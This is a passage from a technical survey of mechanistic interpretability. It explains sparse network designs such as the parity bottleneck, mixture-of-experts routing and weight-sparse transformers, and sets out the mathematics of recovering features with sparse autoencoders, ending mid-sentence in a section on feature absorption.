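Four perpendicular directions in four dimensions involve no superposition. To get more directions than dimensions, Mack and colleagues use longer numbers. With d = 2,048, they use 22 bits, which allows about 4.2 million directions. These can't all be perpendicular, so it matters how much any two overlap.

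In the table, multiplying the signs of rows 1 and 2 place by place gives row 3. The same holds in general: the product of two sign vectors is another vector of the family. The dot product of two directions is therefore the number of plus signs in a third vector, minus its number of minus signs, divided by d. It is enough to show that every vector except the one for feature 0 has nearly equal numbers of each. For the selection of bits that Mack and colleagues took from the theory of error-correcting codes (at the suggestion of the language model Claude Opus 4.6), a known theorem limits the imbalance to 2√d over all coordinates but one. The remaining coordinate is always a plus, which adds 1. Dividing by d gives the bound on the overlap:

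(2√d + 1)/d = 2/√d + 1/d

At d = 2,048 this is about 0.045, which corresponds to an angle of at least 87.4°. Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon overlap by 0.309.

The guarantee applies only to pairs of features. In the two-level version of the design, 48 features are active at once, so one feature's overlaps with the other 47, at 0.045 each, could add up to 2.1 if they all had the same sign. With mixed signs, they would largely cancel.

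Computed directions need very little storage. The fixed selections of bits take up 2,048 × 22 bits, or under 6 kilobytes. A learned dictionary of 32,768 directions would need about 134 megabytes per layer at two bytes per number.

### Searching from the top down

The bottleneck must still identify which features match its input, and scoring every one would be slow. Mack and colleagues arrange the features in levels and search from the top. The top-level features are the coordinates of the residual stream, so scoring one only requires reading its value. The bottleneck keeps the 16 with the largest absolute values as parents, then scores only their children and keeps the best 32. A version with a third level repeats the step and keeps 64 more.

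In that three-level version, the second and third levels hold 32,768 and 131,072 features, and each parent has 256 children. The search scores at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates at the second level and 32 × 256 = 8,192 at the third. These two levels therefore require at most 12,288 dot products, compared with 163,840 for a full search.

The numbering further reduces the computation these dot products require. A child's number is its parent's number with certain bits flipped, so its sign vector is the parent's sign vector multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by a fixed pattern. All parents at a level share the same 256 patterns. The bottleneck can multiply the input by each parent's signs once and then compare all the results with the patterns in a single matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs (the processors most often used for training) do best.

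The price of this shortcut is that a feature whose parents are all inactive can't become active, however well its direction fits the input.

In early experiments, up to 90% of the features died. To prevent this, Mack and colleagues keep a running average and standard deviation of each feature's scores and judge each new score relative to them. A feature whose scores are usually low can then win when it has an unusually good match. They also found that strongly positive and strongly negative scores on the same feature usually corresponded to unrelated concepts, so they treat the two signs as separate features when interpreting the network.

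The bottleneck sits in front of every MLP and provides its only input. Because attention still reads the ordinary residual stream, the guarantee that later computation uses only the listed features holds for the MLPs but not for the whole network. Putting the bottleneck before attention gave a similar loss, but the features seemed harder to interpret.

People fix the directions before training begins, so they can't learn from the directions which features the network needed. They can only discover which property of the text each number comes to represent.

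### Routing tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, that run in parallel. For each token, a small component called the router chooses a few experts and combines their outputs using weights ω that it also computes. Companies use this design because it saves computation, but it can also help with interpretability.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start by observing that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP. This MLP contains the neurons of all the experts, with each neuron's activation multiplied by its expert's routing weight ω, which is zero for experts the router did not choose. With 8 experts of 1,000 neurons each and 2 experts chosen per token, the MLP has 8,000 neurons, of which at least 6,000 are inactive.

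The MoE-X model makes its activations even sparser in two ways. First, it uses ReLU neurons instead of GELU neurons, which rarely output exactly zero and would leave nearly all of a chosen expert's neurons active. Second, it sends each token to the experts that will have the fewest active neurons.

Counting those neurons directly would mean running every expert, which would defeat the purpose of having a router. Yang and colleagues estimate the count instead. They treat the weights that an expert's neurons give to one input coordinate as random draws from a bell curve, and measure the curve's average and spread from the actual weights. The total input to a neuron then also follows a bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that are quick to compute for each token. If the expert has D neurons, about

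D × Φ(μ/σ)

of them will be active, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For an expert with 1,000 neurons, the estimate is 500 when μ is zero and 159 when μ is one standard deviation below zero. The router prefers the second expert. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through this formula, so an expert that the router favours tends to become sparser still.

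The formula sends each token to the expert that is least active on it. This is not an obvious choice, because the formula does not measure which expert would be most useful, but Yang and colleagues report that the model still performs about as well as dense ones. In their preliminary tests on models trained to predict chess moves, wider and sparser MLPs were generally more interpretable, though the sparsest setting was not always the best.

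Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already have some of this advantage. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that their neurons are much less polysemantic than those of dense models. It proposes interpreting each expert as a whole, because the router sends an expert only related tokens. Korznikov and colleagues, citing other work from 2026, write that the active units in these models are still polysemantic. Both claims can be true if routing reduces polysemanticity without eliminating it.

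Making the experts smaller and more numerous would bring them closer to single features, but this is hard to do efficiently on a GPU. Mack and colleagues explain that the GPU has to fetch an expert's weights from memory before it can use them, which is worthwhile only if many tokens in the batch need the same expert. A feature that is active on one token per batch doesn't meet that condition, so the parity bottleneck computes its directions from their numbers instead of fetching them from memory.

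### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In a mixture-of-experts model, nearly every weight is nonzero, even though each token uses only some of them. Weight sparsity permanently removes connections by setting their weights to zero. The leading example is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI. Gao also led the earlier work on autoencoders for GPT-4.

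The argument for sparse training is based on how a neuron reads a feature. In the pentagon, the first arrow is (1, 0), so a neuron can read it with one nonzero weight. The second is (0.309, 0.951), which takes two. If every neuron had only one nonzero weight, neurons could read only the two axes, in either direction, which gives four directions for five features. Similarly, a neuron with 20 connections cannot read a feature spread over all 2,048 coordinates of a residual stream. Training under this limit therefore favors placing each feature on a few coordinates.

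The usual convention, which *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) states explicitly, is that "99% weight-sparse" means that 99% of the weights are zero. For a neuron with 2,048 inputs, the average number of connections left is:

| Weight sparsity | Nonzero inputs per neuron |
|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 2,048 |
| 75% | 512 |
| 99% | about 20 |
| 99.9% | about 2 |

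In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, near the bottom of this table, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. *Circuit Claims* follows their method but makes its main comparison at 75% sparsity, where each neuron still has hundreds of inputs.

Most of the models have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and are trained to predict Python code. Training uses AdamW, a standard algorithm that calculates how far to move each weight from two running averages, one of the weight's recent slopes and one of the squares of those slopes. After each AdamW step, the training procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix. The rule also applies to biases and the vectors that represent tokens.

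As a small example, suppose a matrix has six entries and may keep two. After a step they are

0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7, 0.02, 0.1

and the procedure changes them to

0.9, 0, 0, −0.7, 0, 0

On the next step, AdamW still computes an update for all six weights. A weight at zero can therefore become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that was kept. Otherwise it returns to zero. This may be one reason Gao and colleagues believe their method does not explore the possible sets of connections as efficiently as it could.

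The network starts dense because good connections would be hard to find if it started with few nonzero weights. The number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training and then stays at its target. Stretching this phase to 80% of training helped the largest and sparsest models. Sparser networks need larger steps, so the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, grows in proportion to 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. When only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, this factor is about 32 times its starting value. Gradual sparsification brought no benefit without this increase in the learning rate.

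The recipe also mildly limits activations. At each point where a component reads from the residual stream, computes something, or writes back, it keeps only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between performance and circuit simplicity, but too much made it worse. The residual stream has no such limit, but its activations still became more concentrated as the weights became sparser.

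Several smaller choices support the main rule:

- An RMSNorm replaces LayerNorm. It rescales a vector without subtracting the average, so a zero stays a zero.
- A separate dense table records how likely each token is to follow each other token. It is simple to understand, and it saves the sparse weights from having to memorise common pairs.
- The procedure avoids leaving a neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons. This slightly hurt the loss, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would do it again.
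- Clipping, which limits the size of the slopes in each step, proved essential for stable training.

The researchers describe these settings as a general rule that not every model followed exactly. A bug made the biases and token vectors go from dense to sparse within a few steps in the middle of training. They left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models slightly worse.

An advantage of counting nonzero weights (L0) is that the network can grow while the count stays fixed. Doubling a matrix's height and width quadruples its entries, so if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the fraction that are nonzero falls to a quarter of what it was, and each neuron has half as many inputs on average. Gao and colleagues found that larger models with the same L0 predicted better and had smaller circuits. Reducing L0 at a fixed size also made circuits smaller, but it made predictions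 worse.

Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. So a network that predicts better is not necessarily easier to understand, even when the number of connections is held fixed.

### Costs, and the trouble with scattered zeros

The designs report their costs in different ways, which limits how closely one can compare them.

| Design | What stays nonzero | Cost |
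|---|---|---|
| SoLU without extra LayerNorm | everything, but mostly small | performs like a model 30–50% smaller |
| Sparse Transformer | 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer | needs an MLP 8 times as wide for the same loss |
| Codebook features | 8 codes per attention head | 410 million parameters perform like 160 million |
| Parity bottleneck | 48 features per layer | an estimated 8 to 14 times the training cost |
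| Weight sparsity | about 1 weight in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times the training and running cost |

The estimate for the parity bottleneck multiplies the relative number of training tokens by the relative time per token. The model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss that a dense model reached with 3 billion, or 6.7 times as many, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long overall. For the two-level model with 200 million parameters, the ratios are 9.4 for tokens and 1.47 for time per token, which give about 14.

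These ratios depend heavily on the dense model chosen for comparison. Mack and colleagues planned one dense run for 26 billion tokens and stopped it early, after it had taken 6.8 billion to get close to the target, but 3 billion were enough when they planned for that number and lowered the learning rate on a matching schedule. They used this stricter comparison for the large model. The small dense model came from a run they stopped early, so its true ratio may be higher than 9.4. All of these runs are short by current standards, and the ratios could change in longer ones.

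Even so, the gap between 14 and 100 is wide, partly because of how GPUs multiply matrices. A GPU copies a solid rectangle of numbers from its main memory to a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and specialised circuits called Tensor Cores multiply the whole rectangle at once. Gao and colleagues give 128 by 256 as the largest size for one such operation.

A block of that size has 32,768 entries. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block contains about 33 of them. The chance that a block contains none is far below one in a billion, so the GPU can almost never skip a block and has to copy and multiply all 32,768 numbers to use about 33.

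A program could instead pick out the nonzero weights one at a time, using the GPU's general-purpose circuits, which can work with scattered numbers but are much slower. On Nvidia's H100, the Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the general-purpose circuits about 60 trillion. If only arithmetic took time, this method would be faster when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers also takes time.

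Some GPUs also support a compromise in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This can at most double the speed, and in tests the gain was usually smaller. Even when 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, the GPU can skip only two of every four.

Some of the computation in training is also dense. Choosing which weights to keep requires computing how every weight would change, including those now at zero, which means multiplying two dense matrices. AdamW's running averages are dense too, and discarding most of them harmed training. For the first half of the run, the network hasn't yet reached its final sparsity. Gao and colleagues wrote faster routines for some of these steps but did not build their training around those routines, so they got little of the saving in computation that the network's zeros might suggest.

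The other designs avoid much of this because their zeros fall in convenient places. Skipping an expert skips whole matrices, and the parity bottleneck turns its search into one dense multiplication. But neither design makes the connections sparse, as weight sparsity does. The MLP behind a parity bottleneck has dense weights, so someone who knows which 48 features are active may still have to trace thousands of connections to learn what the MLP does with them.

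Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not to close it. Even a chip built for sparse networks would need extra space for wires that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, so it would fit fewer of these units than a chip for dense networks. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem that faster hardware would not solve. Barez and colleagues still list both problems in 2026. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests developing more efficient methods of training for interpretability and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began to explore the second approach with bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a dense network and those of a weight-sparse one.

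## What mathematics says about recovering features through sparsity

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and sparse training both assume that a sparse description picks out the right features. Mathematical proofs can test parts of this assumption. For an SAE, the questions are whether an activation vector has only one sparsest description and whether the encoder can find it. For a network trained to be sparse, the questions are whether lowering the loss favours neurons with a single meaning and what the network loses if its features can't overlap.

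### When the sparsest description is unique

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, studied how to describe a signal with as few directions as possible. Suppose that every direction has length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two of them. The classical theorem says that if a vector is a combination of *k* directions, and

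k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then every other combination that gives the same vector uses more than *k*. The theorem doesn't depend on what the directions stand for. *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data* applies it to genes, where the aim is to predict the course of breast cancer from only a few of them.

The proof starts with two different descriptions of the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of directions that sums to zero. In this combination, the other directions must cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so there must be at least 1/μ others. The two descriptions therefore use at least 1 + 1/μ directions between them. If one uses fewer than half that number, the other must use more than half.

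In the pentagon, arrows that aren't neighbours overlap by 0.809, so the limit on k is 1.118 and the theorem covers only k = 1. For larger k, the sparsest description can be wrong. The first arrow plus the third equals 0.618 times the second, so when the first and third features are equally active, the sparsest description uses only the second, which is absent.

Recovery fails differently when features 1 and 2 are both active. No single arrow gives their sum, but two other pairs do: 2.618 times the first plus 1.618 times the third, and 2.618 times the second plus 1.618 times the fifth. Counting active features can't identify the true pair, because all three pairs have two. Minimizing an L1 penalty would select the true pair here, since its strengths add up to 2 and those of each other pair add up to 4.236. For features 1 and 3, however, it would select the second arrow alone, as counting does,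 because the total strength is then 0.618 instead of 2.

Real dictionaries have smaller overlaps, but these can't be arbitrarily small. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives the Welch bound, according to which *n* directions in *d* dimensions must have

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

An SAE with 4,096 latents on a 768-dimensional activation vector therefore has a μ of at least 0.0325, so the theorem can cover at most 15 active latents, but such SAEs often use about 40. Mack and colleagues' parity bottleneck guarantees an overlap of at most 0.045, which is low enough for the theorem to cover 11 active features, but its two-level version uses 48.

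Recovery may still succeed at those sizes, because the theorem covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up. If the directions behave like random ones, compressed sensing theory implies that the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to k log(n/k). For k = 40 active latents out of n = 4,096, this expression is about 185, well below 768, although the theory doesn't specify the constant factor that multiplies it.

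Learned directions are probably not that well separated. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that the directions of an SAE form clusters, with small angles between related features. The guarantee is weakest for these features, so an SAE may be better at telling French from algebra than at telling two kinds of algebra apart.

### Why a one-layer encoder can miss it

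Even if a vector has a unique sparse description, an SAE's encoder may not find it. Suppose three features are represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, and at most two features are present at once, with positive strengths. Every nonzero vector then has exactly one description, which uses the arrows on either side of it, or a single arrow if the vector points along one.

Suppose each encoder row equals its feature's arrow. When only feature 1 is present, latent 1 correctly outputs 1. When features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, each feature's arrow adds −0.5 to the other's latent, so both latents output 0.5 instead of 1. Doubling the encoder rows would correct this case, but latent 1 would then output 2 when feature 1 is alone.

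No other encoder row solves the problem. For latent 1 to give the same reading whether or not features 2 and 3 are present, its row must be at right angles to both the second and third arrows. In a plane, only a row of zeros meets this condition, and a latent with such a row gives the same output on every input.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of the argument above and illustrate it with three features in a plane. If there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinear function cannot find the best code for some inputs, even where recovery is possible in principle. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. The argument above also applies to TopK and JumpReLU, since both leave a pre-activation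 unchanged whenever the latent is on.

The theorem shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. It doesn't contradict earlier proofs that some autoencoders recover the true features, because O'Neill and colleagues explain that those proofs apply only near a solution or to particular kinds of data. A more powerful encoder can still have the gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the encoder must also be trained well enough to return the best code.

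Researchers can avoid the encoder's limits by searching separately for the best code for every input, as traditional sparse coding does. This takes more computation, and Bricken and colleagues worried that such methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot access. A neuron in the next MLP is also a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, so it is subject to the same interference as the SAE's encoder. O'Neill and colleagues reply that restricting the encoder to this simple form is too severe, because a transformer's activations come from many rounds of attention and MLPs.

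Both points seem partly right. A stronger encoder is better for finding out what the vector contains, but a single neuron in the next layer may still misread it as a simple encoder does. If the neuron reads feature 1 as 0.5 whenever feature 2 is present, an accurate account of that neuron has to include the error.

### The shapes that encoders assume

The three-arrow example assumed that each feature is a direction with a strength. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when concepts have other shapes. It starts with the set of inputs on which a latent is active.

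With a ReLU or JumpReLU, the inputs that activate a latent form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For the latent to respond to only one concept, a flat boundary must separate that concept from all the others.

Some representations don't allow this. Hindupur and colleagues mention "onion" features, whose meaning depends on magnitude. Suppose vectors of length 1, 2 and 3 in the same direction stand for three different concepts. Any half-space that contains the middle vector also contains at least one of the others, so no ReLU latent can respond to the middle concept alone. TopK doesn't help either. Without biases, scaling the vector scales every pre-activation by the same factor, so TopK selects the same latents at all three lengths.

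TopK can separate concepts by angle, because whether a latent activates depends on the other latents' pre-activations as well as its own. But TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active, which is a poor fit when concepts differ in how many dimensions they occupy. For example, a model may represent whether a statement is true along one direction and the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions.

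| SAE | What separates concepts | Can the number of active latents vary? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | a flat boundary | yes |
| JumpReLU | a flat boundary | yes |
| TopK | the angle between them | no |

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no single design suits every network, and they propose an SAE called SpaDE that allows for both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimension. But their argument is about single latents. A ReLU SAE could still mark the middle of the three vectors with two latents, one active above length 1.5 and the other above 2.5, since only the first would be active for that vector. Neither latent identifies the middle concept by itself, however, so the SAE fails the test that each feature be meaningful alone.

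### When two SAEs must agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when an SAE's features are unique, not whether they are true. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two separate training runs with unlimited data must produce nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations on each input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. This is a minimum requirement, since two runs could agree on the wrong features.

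Two SAEs can learn the same directions and still disagree about which features are active. Both could find the five arrows of the pentagon, but given an input containing features 1 and 2, one could correctly use arrows 1 and 2 while the other used arrows 1 and 3. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen for any *k* of two or more. They construct a dictionary with four directions in one plane, so that either of two pairs can reconstruct the same inputs. For any encoder trained for this dictionary, another reconstructs the inputs just as well with different latents active. The dictionary is artificial, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is common.

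They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs must nearly agree if four conditions hold:

- Both reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most ε.
- Latents that are active on the same input, or on any two inputs, have directions that are sufficiently distinct. If z is any set of activations for these latents and Dz is the vector they produce, then ‖Dz‖² must lie between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for some small δ.
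- Latents occur in varied company. For every latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other, and for any two latents, some pairs of inputs contain one each and share nothing.
- The strengths of the active latents vary freely enough to fill a *k*-dimensional volume, instead of following a fixed formula.

As ε approaches zero, with everything else unchanged, the two SAEs' directions and activations become identical.

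The pentagon fails the second condition for every δ below 1, because the first arrow minus 0.618 times the second plus the third is zero, although the squares of the coefficients add up to 2.38. The classical form of this condition, the restricted isometry property, covers every possible combination of latents. With 40 active out of 4,096, there are about 10⁹⁶ combinations, too many for anyone to check. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur in the data so, as they acknowledge, their guarantee doesn't extend to other data or establish that the features are the true ones.

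The condition on which features appear together causes a problem when one feature is general and another is specific. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "scientist" and one for "Einstein", and both are active whenever Einstein comes up. Any two inputs that share the Einstein latent then also share the scientist latent, which violates the condition. The SAE could satisfy it through feature absorption, with the scientist latent staying inactive on Einstein. The features that meet the theorem's condition would then be stable, but probably not the ones a person would want.

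Low error is also hard to achieve. On activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, scaled to length 1, the SAEs tested had an average squared error between 0.148 and 0.179. The theorem describes what happens as the error approaches zero, but it's unclear whether the error can get that low, because even very wide SAEs seem to leave some.

Nelson and colleagues tried three changes to get closer to the conditions: allowing negative activations, penalising overlaps between directions used together, and using an encoder that refines its answer over five steps. These changes improved agreement between runs in some settings and worsened it in others.

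After the paper was accepted, its authors translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original version of the fourth condition was too weak, so they replaced it and repaired the proof. The computer-checked statements leave out probability, so they cover the main steps but not the theorem exactly as printed.

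### Why a sparse neuron can still have two meanings

Training the network itself to be sparse avoids the encoder gap, since there is no separate encoder. Bricken and colleagues tried several ways of making activations sparse during training, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That limit rules out superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features.

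They trace this to the loss. Language models use cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* nats when the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next. Suppose two features, A and B, are equally common and never occur together, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a single neuron that is either on or off.

If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has zero loss on A. On B it has no information, so it gives all 1,000 tokens equal probability and its loss is ln 1000 = 6.91 nats. The average loss is 3.45 nats. If the neuron responds to both features, the model gives each of the two tokens a probability of one half, and its loss is always ln 2 = 0.69 nats, which is much lower.

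With squared error, by contrast, the two arrangements tie. Let the target be 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. A neuron for A alone gives an error of 0 on A and 1 on B (if the model outputs zeros on B), or 0.5 on average. A shared neuron outputs one half for each token, so its error is always ¼ + ¼ = 0.5.

The comparison changes when A is more common than B and a shared neuron predicts the two tokens in proportion to their frequency:

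| Share of A and B | Cross-entropy, A only | Cross-entropy, shared | Squared error, A only | Squared error, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 3.45 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.0069 | 0.0079 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Under squared error, the dedicated neuron gives a lower loss whenever A is more common than B. Under cross-entropy, it does so only when B makes up less than about 0.27% of the cases. Ignoring a feature is penalized heavily under cross-entropy because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero, while confusing two features adds at most ln 2 to the loss.

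One of the example's assumptions is that the neuron's silence carries no information. If silence always meant B, a neuron for A would be enough to predict both tokens. Bricken and colleagues' own example doesn't need this assumption. It has four equally common features and one neuron, and lets the model use silence as a clue. The cross-entropy loss is then ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 nats if the neuron represents one feature, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats if it represents two. Squared error is again the same in both cases.

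The argument also requires more features than neurons, since with a second neuron A and B could have one each and the loss would be zero. Letting the neuron's strength vary wouldn't prevent sharing, because the neuron could then be weakly active for A and strongly active for B, so sharing would reduce the loss even more. If several neurons can be active at once, the others may show which feature is present, but this doesn't give any one of them a single meaning.

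The argument gives a reason for features to share neurons when neurons are scarce, but it doesn't show how many neurons in a given model will be polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture can't make language models *fully* monosemantic, which leaves room for partial success. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) had earlier reported more hopeful results in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They made small models more monosemantic without raising the loss, by changing which solution training settled on. They also found that adding neurons helped. Changing the solution without raising the loss is only possible where a monosemantic solution does as well as a polysemantic one.

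This pressure affects codebook features, the Sparse Transformer and the parity bottleneck because they all learn mainly by predicting the next token. It doesn't affect SAEs, which learn by minimizing squared error.

### Whether sparse weights remove the pressure

Weight sparsity makes connections scarce, rather than neurons. Suppose that A and B each have their own input coordinate. A shared neuron needs four weights, two incoming to read A and B and two outgoing to promote their tokens, and its loss is 0.69. Two dedicated neurons also need four weights, one incoming and one outgoing each, but their loss is zero. If the network has plenty of neurons but a limited number of connections, sharing a neuron saves none of them and makes predictions worse.

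This roughly describes the wide models of Gao and colleagues, in which the number of neurons can grow while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. The simplest form of the argument therefore doesn't seem to apply to weight sparsity, but it may still apply in a whole transformer. If an earlier layer has already mixed A and B in one coordinate, a single incoming weight carries both, and sharing again takes fewer weights. The number of neurons also has a practical limit.

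Gao and colleagues found that circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss. This fits the argument but doesn't prove that the neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both A and B could belong to one small circuit for a task involving A and another for a task involving B, and it would look simple in each.

### What a network loses without superposition

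The width a network needs without superposition depends on how many features it could compute with it. The pentagon only stores features, while a real layer also computes new ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that receives *m* features, each present or absent, and must compute for every pair whether both are present.

The obvious design uses one neuron for each pair of features. If b₁ and b₂ are 1 when their features are present and 0 when they are absent, then ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons, all monosemantic.

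Their alternative gives each neuron a random subset of the features and a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. A later layer detects whether features 1 and 2 are both present by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are present, all these neurons are active. If features 1 and 5 are present instead, only the few whose subsets also contain feature 5 are active, so the average stays low. As long as few features are present at once, the number of neurons needed for m features grows only like m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

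Those factors matter at realistic sizes. In the simplest version of the proof, where the inputs don't overlap, the number of neurons is proportional to log⁸ m. With natural logarithms, that is about 5 million for 1,000 features, ten times as many as the obvious design needs. The result describes how the number of neurons grows with the number of features, but it doesn't establish which design is smaller for a given network. Still, Hänni and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks with random weights already contain the answers for all pairs, so training wouldn't have to find the arrangement from scratch.

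*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit in the other direction. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange 1,000 features into any order, depending on its weights. There are 1000! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,530 bits to specify one of them. At one bit per weight, a single square matrix would need at least 93 rows and 93 columns.

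In general, computing *F* features of this kind takes at least on the order of F log F bits of weights, and the same holds for pairs chosen freely from a list. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a layer of *n* neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. This limit holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, even if the network makes some errors. Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes close to this limit.

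The number of features that *n* neurons can store grows exponentially with *n*, so a vector could hold far more features than the layer that reads it can use. Hänni and colleagues also warn that an MLP may be unable to combine one feature with another, even if a direction separates inputs with the first feature from inputs without it. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't show that the network can compute with the feature.

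These results suggest that forbidding superposition increases the number of neurons a network needs, but not the number of nonzero weights. Take a layer that computes a million features, each present when a certain pair of 10,000 inputs is present. Leaving out constant factors, a layer with superposition could do this with about 4,500 neurons and 20 million dense weights. Without superposition, the layer needs a million neurons, over 200 times as many. But each neuron needs only two incoming weights, so only 2 million weights are nonzero. Recording which inputs these weights connect to takes about 27 million bits, which is close to the minimum for any network that can compute these features.

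Superposition therefore saves neurons but not much information. A network without it has to be very wide, though most of its weights can be zero. In this example, the matrix of incoming weights has 10 billion entries, and only 1 in 5,000 is nonzero. Weight sparsity would remove the zeros, while activation sparsity alone would leave all 10 billion entries in use. Current GPUs, however, would save little from removing them.

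The extra width needed to avoid superposition depends on how close trained networks come to these limits, and the evidence is mixed. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques, which routes inputs through a separate channel for each output, in small networks after ordinary training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network trained on the all-pairs task that does not approach the theoretical limits, although its designers restricted only the number of neurons and allowed plenty of weights. If large language models also fall well short of the limits, a network without superposition could match them with much less extra width than the worst case suggests.

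## Experiments on artificial data whose features are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't count how many of them an SAE has found. They can do this with artificial data, because they choose each feature's direction and how often it occurs. For every example, they sample which features are present and add up their directions to get an artificial activation vector. They train an SAE on these vectors alone, then compare its latents with the directions they chose.

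Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles. For each planted feature, they find the latent whose direction is most similar. They average these similarities or count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.8. The threshold has to be well above what chance would produce. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature typically has a similarity of about 0.34.

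Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used this measure in an interim report on the Alignment Forum in 2022, a year before SAEs became popular for language models. Early tests of this kind supported the method, but they were fairly easy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that such tests typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 times as many latents as dimensions. (The group includes all three designers of the Sparse Transformer.)

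### Why an SAE absorbs general features

The SAE's loss leads to feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive because a more specific latent also represents the general feature. Suppose that in some artificial text 25% of tokens start with S and 5% of all tokens are "snake". Let *f* be the direction for "starts with S" and *g* the direction for "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector is *f* for "sand" and *f* + *g* for "snake".

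A person would want the solution with one latent for each feature, where both latents are active on "snake". Another solution changes the first latent's encoder row from *f* to *f* − *g* and the second latent's direction from *g* to *f* + *g*. The first latent's pre-activation on "snake" is then 1 − 1 = 0, so it is off, and the second latent reconstructs the whole vector alone. Both latents behave as before on "sand".

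| Solution | Active on "sand" | Active on "snake" | Squared error | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | first | first and second | 0 | 0.30 |
| Absorption | first | second | 0 | 0.25 |

The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the total loss is lower with absorption under any sparsity penalty. The merged direction has length 1.414. If the SAE's directions must have length 1, the merged latent has to be active at 1.414 instead, but the average sum of activations is then 0.271, still below the 0.30 without absorption.

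Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a more general version. They let a number δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with *f* − δ*g* as the first encoder row and *g* + δ*f* as the second direction. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average sum of activations is

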